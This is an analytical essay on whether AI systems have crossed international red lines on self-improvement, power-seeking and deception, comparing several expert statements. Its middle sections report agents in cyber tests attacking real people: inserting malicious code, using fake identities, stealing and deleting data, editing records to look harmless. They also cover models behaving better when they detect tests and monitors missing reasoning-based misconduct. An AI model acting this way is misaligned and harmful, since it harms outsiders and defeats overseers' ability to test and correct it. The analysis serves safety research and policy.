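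A developer could test this directly by giving a model a computing budget on a sealed network and asking it to build a successor at least as capable as itself, without human help. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests included uncontrolled AI research, and no model reached even the early-warning level. Those models are now well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

Developers set thresholds for this danger, but they also revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Revising a threshold is sensible as a company learns more, but it makes the threshold more like an adjustable limit than a fixed prohibition.

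The self-improvement part of the line is therefore worded too vaguely to determine whether AI has crossed it. Better measurements would help, but someone would first have to define how much human help counts as assistance.

### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of incidents are relevant to power-seeking. In both, agents were taking a common kind of cybersecurity test in which they have to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network, but some went after real targets instead.

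UK AISI discovered the first set on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its *Incident Report*, published the following week, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

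In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI's choices made this more likely. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

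The second set, four incidents over seven runs, took place in tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner. In these, the agents succeeded in getting into other people's systems. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

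After finding these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

Did these agents take actions "to unduly increase" their "power and influence"? The word "unduly" is hard to apply in other cases but fairly easy to apply here, because nobody with the authority to do so had given Mythos 5 access to the security company's database.

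Whether the agents crossed this line depends on how the word "to" is read. The agents sought access in order to finish a test. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI also concluded that the agent acted to solve the challenge it had been set. If the line covers only systems that seek power for its own sake, these agents didn't cross it.

That reading would make the line nearly useless, because it would exempt systems that seek access and resources as a means to some ordinary goal, and much of safety researchers' concern about power-seeking involves such systems. It is more sensible to count power sought as a means, and by that standard Mythos 5 crossed the line, although access to one database is a small amount of power and the signatories did not say how much would count.

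This crossing happened during tests whose effects reached the real world, not in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers such activity unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents also come close to crossing the separate Beijing line on cyberattacks, but that line applies only when the losses are serious.

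### How often models attack in simulations

AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models through them to find out whether what happened in July was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had no part in the task. When a model did not try, they looked at its written reasoning for the reasons.

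| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
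| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows show why a single percentage can mislead. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might well have attacked, and OpenAI's later models did attack more. AISI tested the newest of them before its public release and had already reported this behaviour in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

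The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Anthropic's September review described one of its own simulations, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, fairly close to AISI's figure. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs, against 1% or less in AISI's simulations. The two teams did not measure quite the same thing, and an impossible task probably leads to more misbehavior than a hard one. Still, a regulator who saw only AISI's numbers would have a much more favorable view of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than one who saw only Anthropic's.

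Models also sometimes notice they are in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. Most of the other models did so in fewer than 10% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

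### Do models mislead the people who test them?

In July, Mythos 5 deceived strangers by inventing identities and, when someone publicly challenged its code, by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. This does not count under the Beijing line on deception, because the strangers were neither its designers nor its regulators.

A more relevant case is what Mythos 5 led its own developer, Anthropic, to believe. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's first comment on the AISI incident, which was also about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever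 conclusion let it carry on. It regretted having made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

Anthropic's experiments support the later view. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when researchers showed them single pieces of evidence from the incident without the context. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which suggests that questioning a model about its own conduct may be unreliable.

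Järviniemi and colleagues found an even wider gap between what models say and what they do. They replayed the July incident in simulation and edited Mythos 5's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people.

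A regulator who tested these models only by asking them questions would therefore seriously misjudge what they were likely to do. The Beijing wording does not require intent, so it doesn't matter whether a model means to mislead or is just inconsistent. This is the strongest argument that models have crossed the deception line.

The argument that AI systems have not crossed this line rests on the word "consistently". Testers who watched what the models did, as well as what they said, were not fooled for long. Anthropic's experience with automated monitors was similarly mixed. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake, but monitors that watch and block actions live caught this kind of behaviour reliably. An earlier study of a different danger, *UK AISI Alignment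 Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), is also somewhat reassuring. It looked for sabotage of research by four models and confirmed no instances.

Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it otherwise would, much as office workers may stroll to the exit if they think a fire alarm is only a drill. A model that suspects a test of its values may behave better, as workers do when they think their manager is grading the drill.

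AISI's results show a pattern of the second kind. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Either their training had improved their behavior or they had become better at noticing when they were being tested.

The two organisations published their analyses of the July incident on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on why the newer models did better.

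Anthropic had already suggested in September that changes in training explained the improvement. It had some evidence for this, as adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had not used in training. Järviniemi and colleagues do not rule this out, but they cannot confidently tell whether the improvement comes from better values or better detection of tests. Their caution seems right, since a model that detects AISI's tests might also detect Anthropic's.

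This evidence cannot show whether AI systems have crossed the deception line. The signatories ruled out systems that cause regulators to *misunderstand* the risk, and a tester who knows that a low score may understate the risk is uncertain but has not misunderstood it. A regulator who took Opus 5.5's score of zero as proof that it would never attack might be mistaken, but AISI has been careful not to claim that the score proves this.

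## What did the Venice, Shanghai and London statements change?

The Beijing signatories promised to add red lines at later meetings, but the Venice and London groups added none. The Venice group worked out how governments could enforce the existing lines. The Shanghai group focused on AI systems that deceive their developers, and said the danger already existed. The London group wrote about criminals and terrorists who use AI, and mentioned loss of control once, in the last paragraph.

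### Venice and early-warning thresholds

A regulator with only a red line finds out that a model is dangerous after the model has crossed it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) therefore proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability below a red line at which stricter testing begins. For the replication line, a regulator might choose the point at which a model can rent a server and install software on it, but can't yet get a working copy of itself running there. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, so most developers wouldn't have to prove that a weak model is safe.

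Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had suggested a similar scheme of yellow and red lines two months earlier, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Some developers also had thresholds in their voluntary policies, and the Venice signatories wanted to turn this "patchwork" into common rules that governments would enforce. In July 2025 Zhou's laboratory published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that applies the two-level scheme. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and several other dangers. The laboratory used these indicators in its tests that year.

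The scheme works less well for power-seeking, because power-seeking requires abilities that customers want agents to have. Nearly every competent agent would be above the threshold, so it would no longer separate the risky models from the rest.

Thresholds also depend on test scores that reflect what a model can do. A model that hides enough of its ability to stay below the threshold in the first round of tests avoids the stricter round that might have caught it. The Venice signatories warned that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, but they did not discuss models that deceive their testers. The Beijing group had drawn a red line against such models six months before.

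### What Venice asked of developers

A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to submit a safety case before releasing it. The Venice definition requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers can produce something like this for an aircraft because they know how often each part fails. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent will break its rules, and Anthropic and UK AISI got very different rates when they tested the same models.

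The signatories conceded that the science needed to control advanced AI does not exist yet. A government that applied their standard strictly would probably have to keep the most capable models off the market for now, a much stronger policy than the statement's administrative tone suggests.

The Venice statement has weaker rules for training than the Ditchley statement. Its signatories wrote only that governments "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training. This matters because a model can be dangerous before its release, as one of the 2026 break-ins showed.

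Checks would also continue after release, because AI systems will interact with users and with one another in ways that are hard to predict. The signatories suggested a central database of incidents and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. A model would shut down safely if somebody ran it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Engineers could have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do, which would give them professional grounds to refuse if a manager ordered them to release an unsafe model.

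### What Venice asked of governments

Under the Venice plan, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. If a model developed in one country started copying itself onto servers in another, the first country would already have the model on its register and would report the incident. Both countries would then follow a contingency plan they had agreed on beforehand. The signatories did not specify who would run the international body or how quickly a country would have to report an incident.

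The plan only works if countries can check what others tell them. The signatories wanted research into verification, which means ways to confirm claims about AI systems without revealing secrets. Governments would first use these methods on developers, to confirm test results and check that promised safeguards were in place. Later they might use them on one another, for example to confirm that a country had declared its large training runs. The possible tools are independent audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

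The signatories argued that rival states have made agreements before because they trusted the methods of verification. They gave no example, but nuclear arms control is the obvious one. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a missile silo is large and fixed in place, whereas a company can train a model in an ordinary data centre and copy it onto a few disks.

The money would come from global funds that grow to a "significant fraction" of spending on AI research and development, a looser target than the one-third the Ditchley and Beijing groups requested. The statement is inconsistent about who should pay. Its summary relies on governments and philanthropists to keep the research independent, but its detailed section adds corporations. Those corporations would then be funding methods of checking their own claims.

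The best-known request from Venice is for states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their strategic competition over AI capabilities. The signatories limited this area to "academic and technical activity", so rivals could do research together while they continued to compete. Even joint research may be difficult when it concerns mechanisms inside advanced AI chips, because the United States restricts the sale of those chips to China as part of the competition that the carve-out is supposed to avoid.

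### Shanghai and the evidence of deception

Ten months after Venice, the participants in Shanghai addressed the subject that the Venice group had left out. IDAIS quotes them as writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their developers' controls. According to the organisers' summary, the statement supports this with several examples and case studies. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that the earlier groups had described the risks as mostly in the future.

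The signatories warned that people could lose control of AI, but did not claim that this had already happened. Concordia AI also quotes their more cautious warning that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". Evidence that a system deceives people is worrying, but it does not show that they have lost control of it. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, writes that the signatories inferred from evidence of present systems deceiving their developers that systems cleverer than people might escape control later, or that criminals might exploit them.

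That inference is stronger now than in July 2025, when the evidence came mostly from staged tests. Mythos 5 has since deceived strangers on the open internet.

The Shanghai statement was less new than some press coverage suggested. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) calls it the first global appeal to keep AI under human control and aligned with human values, but the Ditchley group had asked for much the same in 2023. Gu contrasts the Shanghai statement with the Beijing one, described there as mainly about preventing misuse, although three of the five Beijing red lines deal with loss of control.

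The Shanghai group made three requests, according to the organisers' summary. It asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (testers trying to make the system misbehave), and monitoring before and after release. It asked the international community to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. It asked researchers to develop systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of added to a finished model.

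Most of the first request was already in the Venice statement. The second may be a bigger change than it looks, because the Beijing group had mostly forbidden abilities, while both IDAIS and Concordia AI describe the Shanghai red lines as limits on what AI systems do. By then the replication line was hard to maintain as a rule about ability, since open models had copied themselves in the Fudan tests. Xudong Pan, first author on the earlier Fudan paper, signed in Shanghai, so the group presumably knew about the results. A rule about actions allows a model to copy itself when researchers ask it to.

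However, a ban on actions is hard to verify before a model is released, because the inspector has to judge what the model will do as well as what it can do. The Shanghai group also asked for monitoring after release, which can catch a model crossing a line but can't verify beforehand that it never will.

Safe design is the most ambitious request, and would reduce the need for such monitoring if it worked. Concordia AI reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a project on formally verifying code written by AI agents at the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. This is useful, but proving that an agent's program is correct doesn't show that the agent is honest about anything else.

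### London and misuse by non-state actors

The London statement changed the subject to people outside government who use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The signatories argued that AI lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm that anyone can cause. They predicted that within a year, by April 2027, groups with "minimal capacity" would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua AIR published the full statement in both languages.

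The London text does not use the phrase "red line" or mention deception. In its last paragraph, the signatories wrote that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about biological risks and about later risks, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems".

The London statement still builds on the two Beijing red lines about misuse and fills some of their gaps. Its signatories were worried about anyone who attacks with the help of a capable system, as well as attacks the system carries out autonomously. The Beijing group had not said which users it had in mind in its line on weapons, but the London group asked governments to measure how much a system helps both experts and non-experts.

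The signatories also adapted the Venice thresholds. If a model had dangerous enough hacking abilities, the developer would have to test it before release and perhaps delay the release. A delay gives software companies time to repair the flaws that the model can find. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take them back. A "legal compact" would make these requirements binding, since the signatories did not think voluntary promises were enough.

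Developers would check the identities of people who use the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and would give trusted defenders access first. The other proposals include better protection for hospitals, power grids and similar infrastructure, arrangements for countries to share signs of AI-assisted attacks, and public money to help replace old software.

The signatories described a similar but slower trend in biology. In two years, AI systems went from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These are mostly tests of knowledge and planning. For practical work, the signatories claimed only that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps". They recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models,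 which they admitted would slow its spread but not stop it. They also wanted every country to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that someone with a dangerous design would still struggle to obtain the material.

Some of these measures would also protect against a system that nobody is using as a weapon. Well-written software resists attacks whether a criminal ordered them or an agent started them unprompted. Identity checks do not offer this protection. The 2026 break-ins began in tests by UK AISI and Anthropic, the kind of users that identity checks are meant to let through.

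### Why the subject changed

Neither of the Tsinghua accounts of the London meeting gives a reason for the new subject, so any explanation is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that cyberattacks had become urgent. The signatories wrote that AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. American experts judged in the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that advances in AI were likely to favour attackers in the near term. Two months after London, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc*, 2026).

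The International AI Safety Report provided some evidence on the other side. It found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Bengio chaired that report and also signed in London. The finding is compatible with the London group's position, because AI can make a human attacker far more dangerous without carrying out the whole attack, and because the group was forecasting the following year.

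Another possibility is that the group chose a subject on which Washington and Beijing could act together. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, and neither has to accept blame for them. The signatories called misuse a "common threat" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The timing also fits, because in May 2026, a month after the meeting, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI, the first since May 2024, according to Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. This evidence is only circumstantial, since neither account connects the London agenda with preparations for those talks.

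The evidence does not fit a stronger version of this explanation, that loss of control had become too sensitive for the Chinese participants. They had made it their main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier and then presented the result to senior Chinese officials. That same week, Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. The subject was still acceptable after London. In July 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) chair's statement called for AI to remain "under human control" and, in the next paragraph, warned about threats to critical infrastructure. When UK AISI reported the break-ins that August, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary by a Tsinghua scholar, treated them as a problem of keeping capable systems under control and noted that Xi had raised the same issue.

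The organisers may also simply pick a new subject each time. They had already covered red lines, enforcement and deception, and Tsinghua AIR describes the London meeting as a discussion of how to prevent widespread harm from AI-driven attacks. If the organisers set that topic beforehand, a statement about misuse would naturally follow, and the brief mention of loss of control is little evidence of how seriously the participants took it. This explanation fits well with the first, since organisers choosing the next topic would look for whatever seemed most urgent. Together, the two explain the change better than politics does, although politics may have made the choice easier.

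### The Chinese and English versions

The English texts of the Venice and London statements are the originals and the Chinese texts are official translations, according to Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) for Venice and Tsinghua AIR for London. The translations are close, and the London clause on loss of control is the same in both languages. The main differences are below, with the Chinese translated back into English as literally as possible.

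| Statement | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | States should "carve out" safety as a cooperative area | States should regard safety as a cooperative area independent of competition |
| Venice | States can "mutually enforce" verification methods | States can supervise one another's use of the methods |
| Venice | Testing before release is not sufficient | Current testing before release is far from sufficient |
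| Venice | Automatic checks during use "should" provide further assurance | Such checks can provide further assurance |
| London | States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to working together on prevention |
| London | "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| London | "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake |

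The London difference over prevention is probably smaller than it looks. A state could satisfy the English wording by working alone, but the signatories also wrote in the English version that coordinated action was necessary. The English report from Tsinghua IIIS has "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese. The mismatch in the figures for money and lives is almost certainly a translation error. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so a translator has to regroup the zeros, and here one figure came out ten times too small and the other ten times too large.

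The difference over testing matters more in practice. In the English version, the Venice signatories held that no amount of testing before release would be enough. A reader of the Chinese version could conclude that better tests would solve the problem, and that monitoring after release is a stopgap. The translators also had trouble with "safety case", which they rendered as an argument, as a literal "safety case" and as a "safety report". Unlike a report, which can merely describe a model, a safety case has to persuade somebody that the model is safe.

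The Chinese translation of "global public good", the phrase in the title of the Venice statement, has changed over time. Economists use the phrase for a benefit that no country can keep to itself, such as the eradication of a disease. Tsinghua AIR (2023) published a translation of the Ditchley statement that described AI safety as a common interest of the whole world. The Venice translators used the standard economic term, *quanqiu gonggong chanpin* (全球公共产品). Li Qiang used similar language in a 2025 speech about helping poorer countries build their own capacity, but he was describing AI itself, not AI safety, as a public good. Officials and scientists could therefore agree on the phrase even if the officials meant access to AI and the scientists meant protection from it.

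The two London versions also define "non-state actors" differently. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese version covers people or groups who act without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company that a government secretly pays would probably meet only the English definition. Such cases are common enough to matter. Three days after the London meeting ended, the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency warned the country to expect more attacks linked to hostile states (Reuters, *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*, 2026).

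## What does the Singapore Consensus say about loss of control?

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for research and does not forbid anything. Its contributors ask scientists to find out which AI systems can copy themselves unaided, and under what conditions, whereas the Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be able to do so. The report could help a research funder choose projects, but it would be of little help to a regulator deciding which models to keep off the market.

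Loss of control kept more of its prominence in Singapore than in London. The London group gave it one clause in April 2026, while the Singapore contributors, who met a month later, gave it a section of its own and much of another. But it still comes last of the seven areas in their opening note for policymakers, after areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and child safety.

### Process and scope

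A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* based on existing research agendas (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Six of the eight have also signed IDAIS statements. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference on 26 April 2025, and the finished report is dated 8 May. The 2026 edition updates that text. Its steering committee and conference participants, this time from 13 countries, commented on several drafts in writing and at a meeting on 18 and 19 May.

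This procedure favours points that few people dispute. The organisers wanted to "demonstrate substantial consensus", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so an idea that divided participants probably had little chance of being included. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research, but they do not describe the disagreements.

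Both editions cover technical research on the safety of general-purpose AI and exclude research on policy. Their scope includes testing whether an agent resists being switched off, but not studying who should have the authority to switch it off. They treat disagreement about values mainly as a technical problem of specifying what a system should do. The 2026 edition applies this limit less strictly, since it opens with the note for policymakers and ends with a request that policymakers make developers disclose more.

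### Loss of control in the 2025 edition

Tegmark and colleagues define loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A shopping program that keeps restoring its own access to a bank card would not count if the owner could close the account. Control could end because people hand it over or because AI systems actively undermine it.

To estimate the risk, the Singapore Consensus proposes that researchers measure how well AI systems can plan and act independently, evade oversight, persuade people, earn or seize money and computing power, carry out cyberattacks, and do AI research. Researchers would also study how often, and why, systems use these abilities against their developers' wishes. The list omits self-replication, although it is the subject of the first Beijing red line and the Fudan group had reported it the year before.

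The contributors disagreed about how likely a loss of control is. Quoting the International AI Safety Report, they note that some experts think it implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They could still recommend the same research, because people who disagree about a risk have a reason to want it measured better.

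Tegmark and colleagues warn, however, that tests may not accurately measure abstract tendencies such as deception and power-seeking. For example, if testers give an agent a job that requires more memory than it has, and count every request for memory as power-seeking, a high score would reflect the job more than the agent's tendency to seek power.

The Singapore Consensus calls a system dishonest if it states something that it internally assesses to be false. This definition is also harder to test than the Beijing wording on deception, which depends only on the effect on designers and regulators. Testers would need some way of seeing what the model takes to be true, and without one the concept is "operationally undefined". If a model misjudges its own hacking skills and repeatedly tells testers that it can't break into a server when it can, this is incompetence under the Singapore definition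 but may be deception under the Beijing wording. The Singapore definition is more useful to developers, because they would fix a model that misjudges itself differently from one that lies.

The 2025 edition also has a long passage on controlling future systems that try to evade control. Three of its ideas matter most here:

- **Scalable oversight** means having less capable systems supervise more capable ones, perhaps in a chain in which each AI checks a slightly stronger one. Tegmark and colleagues want researchers to calculate how often such arrangements would work. If a chain had four links, each link held 90% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole chain would hold only about 66% of the time.
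- **Corrigibility** means that an agent lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. This is hard to guarantee because an agent told to keep a warehouse running can't do so once somebody switches it off, which gives it a reason to resist.
- **Ashby's law**, from the study of control systems, holds that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. A supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" has two responses to an agent that could go wrong in hundreds of ways.

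Ashby's law poses a problem for the Beijing red line on replication, which relies on human approval and assistance. Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's speed, expertise and attention limit which systems they could control, even in principle.

### What researchers should measure in 2026

By 2026 the contributors could cite experiments on several parts of the problem. Casper and Mindermann still think current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control, and they describe assessing the risk as more prediction than empirical science. But they want researchers to track early signs, including replication and resistance to shutdown.

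| Subject | To measure, 2025 edition | To measure, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Not listed separately | Whether a system can copy itself and spread, and in which conditions |
| Power-seeking | Whether a system can earn or seize money and computing power, and how often it uses such abilities against its developers' wishes | The same abilities, and how often and why a system uses them |
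| Deception | Whether a system's statements contradict what it assesses to be true, and whether it can evade oversight | The same, and whether it behaves differently when it notices a test |

A test result applies only to a particular model, task, environment and budget, and to the software that gives the model its tools. Casper and Mindermann want testers to report these conditions, along with how they drew out the model's abilities and what they counted as success. Those reports would have helped readers compare the Fudan group's replication tests with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

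The contributors also added two ways of losing control that the Beijing lines handle badly. In one, people might deliberately release self-sustaining agents. Casper and Mindermann cite a project called Conway, in which agents earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and report fears that such agents could become an "invasive species in cyberspace". The Beijing replication line might cover such an agent if it could copy itself, but a rule that depends on human approval offers little protection when a human wants to release the agent.

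People could also lose control gradually, as AI systems take over more economic, cultural and government roles. A bank might let an AI approve loans, its customers might let AI assistants apply for them, and a court might use another AI to settle the disputes. Each decision to use AI could be sensible and properly authorised, and no single system would have to cross a red line.

The main report no longer has a passage on corrigibility. The closest replacement is practical advice about off-switches in the companion report on agents. An off-switch that the agent can't reach is useful, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem of how to build an agent with no reason to interfere with its off-switch.

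### Models that notice they are being tested

The 2025 contributors mentioned only briefly that a system may act differently when it infers it is in a simulation. A year later, Casper and Mindermann treated this as a major practical problem for safety testing. They cited the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned.

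The simplest remedy is to remove clues that reveal a test, such as invented company names or a server with no other traffic. Testers can also watch for suspicious behaviour during the test. Casper and Mindermann want independent testers to have secure access to models so they can detect and counteract a model's awareness of being tested themselves. Ideally neither side would have to trust the other, because the tester could not copy the model and the developer could not see which tests the tester ran.

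Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, but developers can make this method less reliable by training on that reasoning. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a bad plan in its reasoning, the model may learn to carry out such plans without writing them down. The monitor would then report fewer problems because it was missing more of them.

### AI that oversees AI

In 2025, the Singapore Consensus discussed AI supervision of other AI mostly as preparation for very capable future systems. By 2026, developers were using AI throughout their organisations to build new models, run safety evaluations and supervise other AI. Casper and Mindermann point out that nobody has verified that the supervising AI is aligned. Staff who delegate safety checks to AI may also stop understanding how their own safety process works.

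The Singapore Consensus proposes measuring how far AI research has become automated. Useful measures would include how developers divide research effort between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capabilities work. These measures could help regulators apply the Beijing red line on self-improvement by showing whether the human share of research is falling from one model to the next, though someone would still have to decide how low that share could go.

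Casper and Mindermann also discuss the drawbacks of this research. A method that lets people supervise a more capable system can encourage developers to build systems that people couldn't supervise without it. They also warn against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that doesn't improve safety overall. They suggest that a non-agentic AI, which wouldn't pursue goals of its own, would be a safer supervisor. It would estimate the risk of each action that an agent proposed and block the dangerous ones.

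### Preparing for failures

The report's biggest structural change is a fourth research area, societal resilience, alongside risk assessment, development and control. The 2025 edition covered it only briefly. Casper and Mindermann explain that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough. Most of the incidents they have in mind involve misuse or harm to users, but some of the proposed measures would also help against an agent that nobody controls. These measures include identifiers for agents, monitoring of those who supply agents with computing power, and shared incident reports.

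Planning for failures is compatible with having red lines, just as a school that bans peanuts can still keep an adrenaline injector. The Ditchley and Venice groups had also planned for emergencies, but the Singapore Consensus puts more weight on society's ability to cope with the damage.

The companion report on agents is closer to a manual. Its contributors collected safety practices from developers and governments and grouped them under ten principles:

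- An agent gets only the access that its current task requires (least privilege).
- Every agent has an identity that others can trace.
- Records of its actions are complete enough to audit.
- Developers test it before deployment.
- It withstands attacks and manipulation.
- Groups of agents remain stable when they interact.
- Monitors check its behaviour while it runs.
- People can interrupt it, using controls that it cannot disable.
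- People can follow its reasoning and decisions.
- People review actions that are risky or irreversible.

Least privilege is a practical substitute for the word "unduly" in the Beijing line on power-seeking. An engineer can more easily check whether a weather-forecasting agent has access to the payroll than judge whether it has too much power. The rule is weaker when the task itself is harmful, because an agent whose job is to censor newspapers may need access to every newspaper's systems.

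Official guidance in rival countries also overlaps on this point. According to Casper and Mindermann, China's industry ministry tells organisations to enforce least privilege and to bar agents from using administrator rights, while the US standards agency suggests different levels of trust for different settings. Singapore asks developers to limit each agent's tools. None of this guidance is binding, and the contributors call their findings exploratory, particularly where many agents interact.

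### Red lines still to define

The Beijing signatories wanted a way to measure their red lines before any AI system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. That work was unfinished in 2025, when Tegmark and colleagues listed technical "red lines" or risk thresholds among the subjects for future work, and in July 2026, when "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" was on the list of priorities for loss of control. Three of the Beijing signatories, Bengio, Yao and Russell, sat on the 2026 steering committee.

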